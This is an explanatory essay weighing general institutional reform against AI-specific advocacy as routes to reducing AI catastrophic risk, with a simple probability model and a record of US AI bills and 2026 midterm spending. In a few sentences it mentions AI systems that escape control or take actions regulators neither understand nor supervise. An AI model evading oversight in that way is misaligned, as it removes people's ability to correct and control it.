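# General Institutional and Political Reform as a Route to AI Safety

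## The choice between general reform and AI-specific advocacy

People who want to lower the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) can try to change what governments do about AI or how governments work in general. Campaigners for AI rules ask for measures such as mandatory safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. Reformers work for more capable civil services, legislatures that can write sound laws, and elections that reward politicians for foresight, and they expect better governments to handle AI better along with everything else. A foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both approaches. A graduate cannot work at an AI policy group and in a finance ministry at the same time, although people, unlike grants, can switch later.

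Writers on both sides use "capacity" and "governance" loosely, and the comparison needs tighter terms.

### Terms

*AI catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or systems that pursue goals of their own. A terrorist group designing a pathogen with an AI model's help would be a case of misuse. "AI-enabled power grabs", in which a small group uses AI to take and keep control of a country or more, fit the definition only loosely because some humans remain in charge. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours placed them near the top of its list in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). Whether to count them affects the choice between general reform and AI-specific advocacy, because general reformers often try to strengthen courts, legislatures and free elections, which are the ordinary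 defences against a seizure of power.

*AI-specific advocacy* covers lobbying, campaigning, election spending and public persuasion in pursuit of rules for AI, such as a law that makes developers of *frontier AI* (the most capable general models at a given time) publish their safety plans. The rules sought may be strict or lax, and companies do this work as well as safety groups. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a national framework that would build on the safety laws of US states.

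*General reform* means changes to how government works that are not about any one policy issue, such as quicker hiring in the civil service or a different voting system. Reformers usually have one of three things in view:

- *State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. During the COVID-19 pandemic the United States went without reliable rapid tests for much longer than similar countries did, which 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions* gives as a possible case of poor emergency procedures.
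- *Legislative capacity* is the staff, expertise, time and procedures that let a legislature understand an issue and pass workable law. A committee whose own staff can spot a loophole in a draft definition of "frontier model" has more of it than a committee that depends on lobbyists for the text.
- *Electoral incentives* are what politicians gain or lose at the ballot box by acting in a given way. A minister who pays for a vaccine stockpile bears the cost before the next election, while the benefit may come long after it or never. Riley Harris's summary of *Longtermist institutional reform*, a paper by the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill, describes the result: political institutions tend to decide with only the current generation, or even the current election cycle, in mind.

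A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue up the political agenda, as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did for reactor safety in 1979. An AI accident of that kind would help whoever had a workable bill ready. It would also quickly show whether the government could carry out the bill.

*Targeted capacity*, which means building AI expertise inside government, falls between the two routes. Alongside its call for rules, the OpenAI proposal would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing advanced models. The essay *Radical Optionality* builds a whole strategy on the idea, arguing that governments should avoid overregulating now and use the time to acquire the information and legal authority to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, a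 research centre that trains specialists in AI policy, describes expertise and staffing inside government bodies as uncomfortably scarce.

### Where the question came from

The question took its present form inside effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. At a retreat in July 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead presented *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, which asked whether people should prepare for specific challenges or build humanity's general ability to deal with whatever comes. In 2017, Jess Whittlestone wrote a profile for 80,000 Hours on "improving institutional decision-making". She ranked it among the most pressing problems because she thought better decisions in important institutions would help with almost every other problem.

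Interest grew, but with little agreement on what the subject was. In December 2020 Moss, Clayton and Green announced a volunteer working group to clarify it. They defined the aim as raising the technical quality of the most important decisions made by the world's most powerful institutions, and bringing those decisions closer to effective altruist values. In their view, making a good decision involved framing the question, gathering evidence, reasoning soundly and committing to act. They left open whether the subject included legislatures. "Institutional decision-making" is thus narrower than general reform in some respects and wider in others. It includes both a forecasting team at an intelligence agency and the board of a private company.

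The working group became the Effective Institutions Project. In an August 2021 framework, it described two ways to get better outcomes from an institution. The institution can widen its goals to include everyone its decisions affect, or it can get better at reaching the goals it already has, which does harm if those goals are bad. To find out where such work would do the most good, the project's researchers started from a list of 1,207 institutions, profiled 41 of them, and modelled what a large, well-designed philanthropic investment in each might achieve. Seven ranked in the top ten both for human wellbeing over ten years and for reducing existential risk (the chance of an event that permanently ruins humanity's prospects) over a hundred years. Among the seven were the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, along with the US National Security Council and the president's Executive Office.

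The same analysis, which the Effective Institutions Project published in March 2022, estimates that $100 million a year might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk over a century. This figure deserves little weight, because the researchers asked readers not to take it literally, the whole exercise took 250 to 300 hours, and the investments in the model were hypothetical. The ranking is more informative, because the researchers set out to improve institutions in general and arrived at a handful of bodies, several of them at the centre of AI development.

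The project moved the same way. *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, a Founders Pledge recommendation to donors, reports that most of the project's resources now go to AI. Its staff try to persuade technology companies, governments and international bodies to act more cautiously, bring together rival factions among people who work on AI, and advise large donors. They also commission reports on how particular institutions, such as the National Security Council, could respond better to AI, which is targeted capacity in the sense above. The project also runs *The Foundation Layer Fund*, which makes grants for AI alignment, verification of treaties and defences against AI-enabled pandemics. The fund's manager is Tyler John, whose paper with MacAskill had argued for reforming government on behalf of future generations.

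80,000 Hours also changed course in April 2025, when it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its new effort into the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Two months later it removed institutional decision-making from its list of top problems. The main reason it gave was that work to improve our ability to solve problems is hard to rank against the problems themselves. It kept the article online and cited no reform that had failed. The removal is therefore poor evidence that general reform does not work, though together with the April announcement it shows where an influential adviser now directs people. In March 2026, its list still included a related topic, the use of AI tools to improve decisions at critical moments, which Qureshi (2025) discusses at length in *Using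 AI to enhance societal decision making*.

Another argument within the movement starts from the risks. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, environmental collapse and dangerous AI have little in common technically, but the remedies for all of them include laws, enforcement and agreements between states, which only governments can supply. Some critics of the movement's priorities conclude that inept and autocratic governments are the largest source of long-term risk, and that advice from think tanks is wasted on officials who cannot act on it. They apply this to AI by arguing that if the only reliable protection against a dangerous system is a physical limit on what it can reach, somebody has to write that limit into law and inspect the sites. Proponents make a much stronger case for why governments matter than for how to repair them, and have tended to ask others to look for the method.

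### The two positions

The best case for general reform is that it helps with many problems at once. Faster civil service hiring, for example, would help the agency that tests AI models, the one that watches for new diseases, and agencies nobody has thought of creating yet. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* applies this reasoning to political short-termism. It argues that if the quality of government affects how likely and how severe future disasters are, reforming political institutions could be an important way to prevent them.

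Broad interventions are most valuable when the future is hard to predict. Beckstead gives the example of a person in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to communicate as well as possible. Drafting telephone designs would be useless, but teaching, or defending science against its political and religious enemies, would bring the telephone nearer. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* collects several such arguments, along with a reply from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord points out that most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so people today can identify and work on threats that did not exist in 1500. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow work.

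Ord's first point applies strongly to AI, because the danger and the companies involved are already known. But nobody knows whether the first disaster will come from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a system that escapes control, and a rule written for one may miss the others. Informed people also disagree about whether some safety work does good at all. 80,000 Hours gives the example of research on the largest models, which may help make them safe or may speed up the development of more dangerous ones. A government that weighed such questions well would be useful whatever the answers turned out to be.

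Reformers also argue that AI-specific advocacy relies on ordinary government working, and this argument has become more pressing as people question institutions they used to take for granted. A group that persuades the US Congress to fund an AI testing agency has achieved little if the president can refuse to spend the money. On this view, protecting basic rules, such as the legislature's control of spending, comes before any particular bill.

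80,000 Hours argues that people who think one problem is much more urgent than the rest will usually do better to work on it directly. Suppose, for example, that governments neglect climate change because people favour immediate concerns over distant ones. A researcher could study that bias and find a good remedy, but using it to cut emissions might be very hard. Working out the best ways to cut carbon at a think tank would probably achieve more, because direct work targets the specific obstacles to solving the problem. 80,000 Hours also has doubts about institutional reform, because people in the field disagree about what to do first and institutions resist practices that take effort now for benefits later. Critics add that the larger reforms may take too long.

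As an exception to this argument, improving how decisions are made may be a necessary step when a solution cannot be put into practice without it.

The better choice depends on the donor's aim and on whether an AI bill can pass. Suppose, for illustration, that $10 million for civil service reform would lower each of five catastrophic risks, including AI, by 0.01 percentage points, while the same sum for AI-specific advocacy would lower only AI risk, by 0.03 points. A donor who cares equally about all five risks should fund reform, which removes 0.05 points in total, compared with 0.03 for advocacy. A donor who cares only about AI safety should fund advocacy, which lowers AI risk three times as much as reform does. Now suppose the legislature is too deadlocked to pass any AI bill and the reform money could help break the deadlock. Advocacy would then do almost nothing to lower AI risk, and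 both donors should choose reform.

So the breadth of reform, its main attraction, matters much less to someone concerned with a single risk. For that person, the strongest reason to choose reform is that AI policy cannot advance without it. The two routes also overlap in places. 80,000 Hours notes that better governance of the companies that build high-stakes technology improves decision-making and may also be one of the best direct ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

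Someone choosing between general reform and AI-specific advocacy can start by identifying what currently blocks good AI policy, which might be a lack of political will, a lack of expertise or a government that cannot pass and enforce laws. They can then review how well AI-specific advocacy has worked, followed by reforms of the civil service, legislatures and elections, and efforts to build AI expertise inside government. They can check their reasoning against the histories of tobacco, climate and pandemic policy, where campaigners and officials have worked on both rules and institutions for decades. Finally, they can estimate what one more dollar or year of work would add on each route, and consider whether a more capable government might in some circumstances make an AI catastrophe more likely.

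## Finding what blocks good AI policy

Some governments want to regulate AI but cannot write, pass or enforce a sound law. They need better staff, procedures or powers, which reformers may be able to supply. Others do not want to regulate AI and need persuading, which is work for campaigners. The obstacle differs between countries and between US states. Assessments of it also go out of date, because political interest in AI can change within months, while the skills of a civil service usually take years to change.

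### From a risk to a working rule

A government's response to a new risk depends on five steps: officials notice the risk, political leaders put it on the agenda, the legislature enacts a rule, agencies carry it out, and lawmakers or regulators revise it as the technology changes. Failure at any step can leave the public unprotected, and each failure shows up differently.

If officials learn about dangerous failures from journalists, or from the company responsible long after the event, the government is failing to notice problems in time. A short list of known incidents does not by itself show that AI systems are safe. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares countries statistically and finds that those whose governments had better online services were less likely to have any publicly visible AI incident the following year. They may have run safer systems or dealt with failures before the public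 could see them, and the comparison cannot show which. Countries with more skilled people also had larger growth in AI talent, so a capable state may get more AI without getting a clearer view of its risks. Requiring companies to report incidents would probably help here more than a better-organized administration.

The problem is agenda-setting when officials know about a risk, and may even have asked the public about it, but nobody with power spends time on it. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI risks in *Lost in Translation*, and concluded that much of what citizens wrote did not make it into policy. Leaders' interest also comes and goes. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone contrasts the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 with the Paris AI Action Summit of early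 2025, where US vice president JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

Whittlestone suggests three responses to a government that has lost interest. Campaigners can try to raise interest with better arguments, aimed at decision-makers or the wider public. They can accept the current level of interest and propose measures that also serve other goals. For example, a government that cares mostly about growth may still pay for a body that tracks what AI systems can do. Such measures can build AI expertise inside a government that has no wish to regulate. Or campaigners can draft rules now so they are ready for a focusing event, such as an accident or a startling new capability.

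Trouble at the enactment link shows up as many bills and very few laws. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin counted 150 AI bills in the US Congress between 2017 and August 2025. Three passed, none of them on AI safety, and 89 stalled in committee. Much of this has little to do with AI, because Congress finishes few bills on any subject. The researchers report that Congress passed or voted down 4.23% of AI bills, although their own counts (three passed, one declined) give 2.7%. Both figures are below the 6.25% they report for all bills.

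US states pass far more. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), 219 of the 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025 became law, or about 21%. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (Khan, Akengin and colleagues) analysed 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while support from both parties decided whether a bill became law. More staff and time might help a committee get through its bills, but would not by themselves win the other party's support.

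Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) also tried to separate the states that choose not to act from those that cannot. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, they found that younger, richer and Democratic-leaning states introduced the most AI bills. Some wealthy states with Republican voters or governors had little activity, while several poorer states with Democratic governors, such as New Mexico, introduced few bills on transparency. The researchers recommend investment where states lack capacity, and coalition-building or a different framing where ideology is the barrier. Their evidence is indirect, since they counted bills introduced, and a state's income is only a rough guide to how well its legislature works.

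Their follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), reports that states with few technically trained workers tended to leave AI bills unpassed, which fits a shortage of expertise. But richer and better-educated states had higher failure rates, and the researchers suspect that these states propose more ambitious bills, which draw more opposition. The type of bill also mattered. Of 114 bills on governance structures, which attract little ideological resistance, 44 passed. A bill that never got a hearing therefore suggests a different problem from one that industry lobbyists fought line by line.

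Failures in carrying out a rule are harder to see, because the law looks complete. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers which public bodies hold a mandate over AI, but not whether they have the specialist staff, budget or technical skill to use it. The signs to look for are empty posts, missed deadlines and company reports that nobody reads. In *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), an interviewee involved in North Carolina's AI policy said that the people who had to carry it out were overwhelmed, and that the state had paced some commitments to the capacity available. According to the state's roadmap, the state will also have to realign existing funding.

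Missed deadlines can mislead, though, because a government may lack either the ability or the will to meet them. The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, and Quartz reported that the European Parliament later voted to delay compliance for high-risk systems until late 2027, with some rules for medical and automotive uses delayed until 2028. The trade and development partnership eTrade for all treats the delay as evidence that the EU's ambitions exceeded its capacity to regulate. Quartz presents it as a retreat, alongside a European Commission proposal to loosen parts of the EU's data protection law. The EU's use of the extra time should help show which interpretation is right, since hiring inspectors and finishing technical standards would suggest it lacked capacity, while weakening the requirements would suggest it was losing the will to regulate.

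The last link, revision, is weak when a rule stays the same after the facts behind it have changed. For instance, a law that defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less. Revision also needs evidence about whether the rule works, and there is little. According to *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, this is because most frameworks are too new to evaluate, and it is hard to trace how a regulation changes behaviour and whether that change leads to better outcomes.

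### A simple model

Doing one step well cannot make up for failing at the next. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on assessments of AI systems in the Global South, gives the example of a model that predicts landslides. The model's value depends on whether the state can get a warning to a village, then protect and rescue the people there.

Multiplication captures this. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, discusses an early version by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, who compared the steps in carrying out a programme to events whose probabilities multiply. If each of five links holds with a probability of 0.8, to take an illustrative figure, all five hold only about a third of the time. For comparing advocacy with reform, three factors are enough:

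Risk reduction = P(enacted) × P(carried out well) × effect

P(enacted) is the chance that a given rule becomes law, so it covers the noticing, agenda and passage stages. P(carried out well) is the chance that agencies then apply the rule competently. The effect is the share of AI catastrophic risk that the rule would remove if agencies applied it competently. Revision counts toward the effect because an outdated rule removes less risk.

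Suppose a policy has a 0.3 chance of enactment and a 0.4 chance of good execution if enacted, and would cut the risk by 20% if both happen. The expected reduction is 0.3 × 0.4 × 20%, or 2.4% of the risk. A campaign that raises the chance of enactment by 0.05 adds 0.4 percentage points to that reduction, and a reform that raises the chance of good execution by 0.05 adds 0.3, so the campaign does more. If the chance of enactment rises to 0.7, the campaign still adds 0.4 points, but the reform adds 0.7.

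| Illustrative P(enacted) | Expected risk reduction | Gain from 0.05 more on enactment | Gain from 0.05 more on execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

The gain from improving one factor equals the size of the improvement multiplied by all the other factors, so the best factor to improve is one that is low while the others are high. If a rule is more likely to pass than agencies are to carry it out well, raising the probability of good execution adds more than raising the probability of enactment by the same amount. If both probabilities are very low, say 0.1, raising either by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the chance that the rule passes and is carried out well, and a donor should consider working on both or choosing a different rule.

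Raising enactment by a point rarely costs the same as raising execution by a point. In the first example, a point of enactment is worth a third more than a point of execution, so reform is better value if a point of execution costs less than three-quarters as much.

Campaigners can also change the rule. Raising the effect from 0.2 to 0.25 in the first example would add 0.006, more than either of the other steps, but a stronger rule usually draws more opposition. If it lowered the chance of enactment from 0.3 to 0.24, the gain would disappear. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser 1981) formally models this trade-off, with the chance of adoption depending on who gains from a policy, who loses, and by how much. Its review of ten pieces of environmental legislation covers some ways to spread the costs and benefits, such as phasing a policy in or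 coupling it with another bill.

The model's values are hard to estimate from real data. At the federal level, 3 of 150 bills became law, a rate of 2%, while the state rate for 2025 was 21%. Both rates favour advocacy unless execution is even less likely to succeed. But they include many bills that nobody pushed hard, so they probably understate the chances of a well-funded campaign. There is no comparable record for execution.

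### Where the model fails

The multiplication treats the probabilities as if they did not affect one another. But a state that people regard as incompetent finds it harder to win support for new rules, since opponents can point to the last programme it mishandled. Reform can therefore raise the chances of both enactment and execution. Suppose, again for illustration, that a civil service reform lifts execution from 0.40 to 0.45 and that the government's better reputation lifts enactment from 0.30 to 0.32. The combined gain is 0.0048, more than the 0.004 from the campaign. A rise of little more than 0.01 in the chance of enactment would be enough to match the campaign. Conversely, a badly run AI law could make the next one harder to pass.

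Bowen showed that the estimated chance of success is much higher without Pressman and Wildavsky's assumptions. Supporters of a policy can, for example, try again after a failure, combine several approvals into one, or build momentum so that each agreement makes the next more likely. If a bill has a 0.3 chance of becoming law on each attempt, three independent attempts have about a 0.66 chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts at the same bill are seldom independent, since a president who vetoed it last year will probably veto it again.

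Alexander (1989) re-examined the model in *Improbable Implementation* and found that its conclusion depended on its assumptions and that its probabilities had no empirical basis. The same criticism applies to the numbers here. They help identify what someone would have to believe to prefer one route, but not whether that belief is correct.

### Competence and good aims

The model also assumes that a government that carries out its decisions well is doing something useful. Lizka Vaintrob questioned this in *Disentangling “Improving Institutional Decision-Making”* (2021). She was then an intern at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and warned that she was no expert and had simplified a great deal. Her rough formula is that the benefit from an institution equals how closely its aims match the general good, multiplied by the quality of its decisions and by other factors such as its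 power.

Aims can be harmful, so the first number can be negative, in which case greater competence increases the harm. Suppose a reform raises the quality of an agency's decisions from 0.4 to 0.6. If the agency's aims score 0.5, the benefit rises from 0.2 to 0.3, but if they score −0.5, the harm rises by the same amount.

Vaintrob therefore distinguished two kinds of reform. *Value-neutral* reform improves how institutions make decisions, whatever their aims. Her examples include voting reform and general decision-making tools. *Value-oriented* reform either improves an institution's aims or improves its decisions only where its aims are already good. She favoured value-oriented reform, and thought a broad reform should improve both aims and decisions.

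She considered several defences of value-neutral reform. One is that most institutions may have fairly benign aims, since they exist to benefit somebody and few set out to do harm. She found this plausible but worried that a few very harmful institutions could outweigh the rest. Another is that better decision-making also improves an institution's aims, but she saw no clear reason why it should. On her account, someone who wants to strengthen a whole civil service for the sake of AI safety should explain why its agencies would use their new ability to reduce AI risk.

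Ian David Moss, who had helped announce the working group on the subject in 2020, replied in the comments. His main objection was that the model left out power. Denmark's government may make better decisions on average than the US government, he argued, but it would be hard to claim that its decisions matter more. He thought an institution's resources count for much more in the short term than the quality of its decisions, so reformers should give power at least as much weight as aims. Vaintrob agreed that power mattered and said she had set it aside to keep the model simple.

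Moss also pointed out that an institution's stated aims can differ from its real ones. An American health insurer officially exists to improve the health of millions of people, yet it may treat them badly to grow. Vaintrob answered that she meant the real aims, so making such a company live up to its mission would count as improving its aims. Similarly, a government that praises AI safety but severely underfunds its testing agency would need to be made to live up to its stated aims.

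Two of Moss's other points favour reform. Good tools may reach well-meaning groups first, because they spread through professional networks, and he thought this was happening with the forecasting site Metaculus. Reformers can also do good inside an institution with doubtful aims by working with one team or on one decision. For example, an official could improve how a trade ministry assesses exports of AI chips, even if the ministry's main aim is to increase sales.

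### Unwilling or unable?

Four years later, in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob argued that the US government was falling behind private companies in its use of AI, and that ordinary competence might not be enough for the problems ahead. AI could change society too fast for officials to follow, and without better tools for checking compliance, companies and their systems might take important actions that regulators neither understood nor supervised. She wanted agencies to hire technical staff, buy AI products more easily and repair their digital infrastructure, with safeguards against rushing.

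A critic in the discussion that followed replied that a lack of willingness, rather than competence, was holding back good regulation. His evidence was SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier AI safety, which he considered competent enough but which the governor vetoed in 2024. He argued that AI companies will resist even well-drafted rules, while polls show that most of the public supports regulation, so the best route is to persuade politicians to do what voters already want. He also feared that officials who depend on AI systems would be less willing to restrict them. He added that technical experts tend to favour regulation less, so hiring more of them could weaken support for rules inside government.

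Vaintrob answered that good policy needs both competence and willingness. She thought the United States was not on track for competence, and that nobody should be confident about how willingness would develop. She observed that many plans for AI governance assume a federal government that can require companies to test their models and can tell when they have not. She also thought that officials who had no expertise of their own, or only one AI supplier, would be more open to undue influence from the companies.

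Another participant took a middle position, arguing that people often oppose AI regulation because they expect the government to make a mess of it, so a more competent government would win more support for it. The critic agreed that this was probably true but called it an extremely roundabout way to get AI rules, since improving the whole government would take a long time and public opinion would take even longer to catch up. The participant mostly agreed, and conceded that building public trust in government would be a dubious strategy for someone who expects powerful AI soon. He still thought government competence was a good investment for its many other benefits, and noted that effective altruists gave it almost no money while giving a great deal to campaigns for regulation.

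California's later record supports the critic. According to eTrade for all, the same governor signed SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. To get from a veto to a law within a year, the state needed a bill the governor would accept, rather than a more capable civil service. His signature does not show whether the state can enforce the law.

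In Washington too, the immediate obstacle has been political. In September 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Two months later, after the elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) found an appetite for AI rules among members of the new Congress, though their bills would still have to survive a presidential veto. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that prefers light regulation, so he had little reason to encourage that appetite by exaggerating it.

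Agencies need time to hire and train people, so the value of a reform depends on the chance that a law will be in force when the reform is complete. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a federal AI law is 0.3 this year and 0.7 within three years, and that a testing agency needs three years to build a competent staff. A donor deciding whether to help build that staff should use 0.7, which makes better execution worth more than better odds of enactment, even before any law has passed. A donor who used 0.3 would conclude that enactment is the weak link and pay for advocacy. This reasoning supports general reform less than targeted capacity, because a government can probably staff one agency in three years but is unlikely to rebuild its whole civil service in that time.

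## Measuring what AI-specific advocacy has achieved

By December 2026, safety campaigners in the United States had helped to win transparency laws in California and New York and had stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws, but they had not won a federal law. Most of what they won was weaker than what they had first asked for, and events or allies with other aims contributed as much to some of it as the campaigners did.

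### State laws

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in 2024 with the backing of advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

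Before the final vote, Wiener responded to critics by dropping a proposed regulator for frontier models and narrowing the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024, arguing that a law based on model size and cost would miss smaller models used in dangerous settings. He then asked a group of experts to recommend an approach. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around it.

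SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators removed independent audits from an earlier draft, and the final law imposes no duty of reasonable care and no shutdown requirement, so a company with a weak plan can comply by following it.

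New York's RAISE Act lost some of the same provisions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text with California's. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and gained a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

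*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS that follows state bills up to June 2026, found the same pattern across the states. The most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. Campaigners had made enactment more likely by accepting a smaller effect, since a rule that companies already follow removes little risk.

A weaker bill that is more likely to pass can be better or worse than a stronger one. If, for illustration, SB 1047 would have removed 4% of AI catastrophic risk and had a one-in-three chance of being signed, its expected reduction in risk was about 1.3%. A transparency law that would remove 1% and is almost certain to pass has a slightly lower expected reduction. The veto of SB 1047 does not by itself show that the bolder bill was a mistake, particularly since the veto led to the expert report that SB 53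 drew on.

Modest laws may also make stronger ones easier to pass. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires outside audits of whether a company follows its own safety plan, a kind of check that California had dropped a year earlier. That November, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI labs (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). The shutdown proposal takes up a concern from Wiener's vetoed bill. We can't be sure that the earlier laws led to the later ones, because public alarm about AI also grew over the same two years.

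### Stopping the federal override

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Had the Senate agreed, the ban would have covered both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so campaigners' later wins in the states depended on defeating it.

The newsletter Transformer reconstructed the last few days in *Who really won the moratorium fight?* Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a Sunday to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and the use of artists' likenesses. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work as Blackburn intended. Advocacy groups passed it to Senate leaders on Monday, while the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly pressed Blackburn's office to drop the deal. She had done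 so by late Monday, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Transformer gives the safety groups a lot of credit but calls the result more a victory for opponents of big technology companies than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept the ban as long as it spared laws protecting children and artists, and many of the groups that opposed it cared mainly about those issues. Transformer guesses that a ban aimed only at laws on extreme risks would have passed. That can't be tested directly, but Congress has since had chances to override state frontier laws and has not done so. Later in 2025, Republicans dropped a similar block from the annual defence bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

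The episode is probably the best value for money in the record of AI-specific advocacy. A few organisations, one of them with a legal analysis written in a night, helped to protect every state AI law that followed. But they had powerful allies and were defending an existing arrangement, and getting a new rule through Congress is much harder.

### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft would have required frontier developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their safety measures were adequate and whether the developers followed them. The June text did not force companies to accept the auditors' recommendations, though an aide to Trahan said the introduced bill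 would. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a legal basis and its own budget.

In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could cancel all three state laws on frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported, citing Trahan's office, that it could also have blocked a California requirement to disclose summaries of training data.

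The exchange divided the people who wanted a law. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without a narrower override and stronger federal powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, criticizes the advertisements in *The Flood*, pointing out that they focused on the override and barely mentioned the safety provisions. He fears that other politicians will hesitate to offer compromises. In his view, the group expected better terms later and was tied to allies, such as unions and child safety campaigners, who would never have traded state powers for narrow rules on frontier AI.

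Leicht concedes that the draft would almost certainly have failed anyway. Transformer reported at the time that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the elections, and that Republican leaders were sceptical too. The advocates therefore probably lost little by opposing the draft in June, but they could lose more by opposing a similar offer in a Congress able to pass it.

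In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that grow with the developer's size, including independent audits, risk-management plans and reports of serious incidents. The bill's sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state laws.

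Senators worked on their own versions. One draft would have created a legal duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a bill that the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating was still far from agreement, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

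None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues report that the update adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve their successors and sets a federal minimum that states may exceed. The second change removes the feature that safety groups had fought hardest. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to introduce a new one.

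The new Congress will be friendlier, but neither party will be able to pass most bills alone. The morning after the elections, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides spent heavily on the November elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network financed by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single national set of rules. The rival Public First network, backed by the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Other groups campaigned against the industry's influence in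 general.

Published spending totals differ because they count different things. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses federal filings up to 6 November and divides the money by side. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes its total from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) covers only the two main networks' spending before the general election campaign.

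| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gage | $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs: $27.9 million on the industry side, $44.4 million from safety groups and critics of the industry |
| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |

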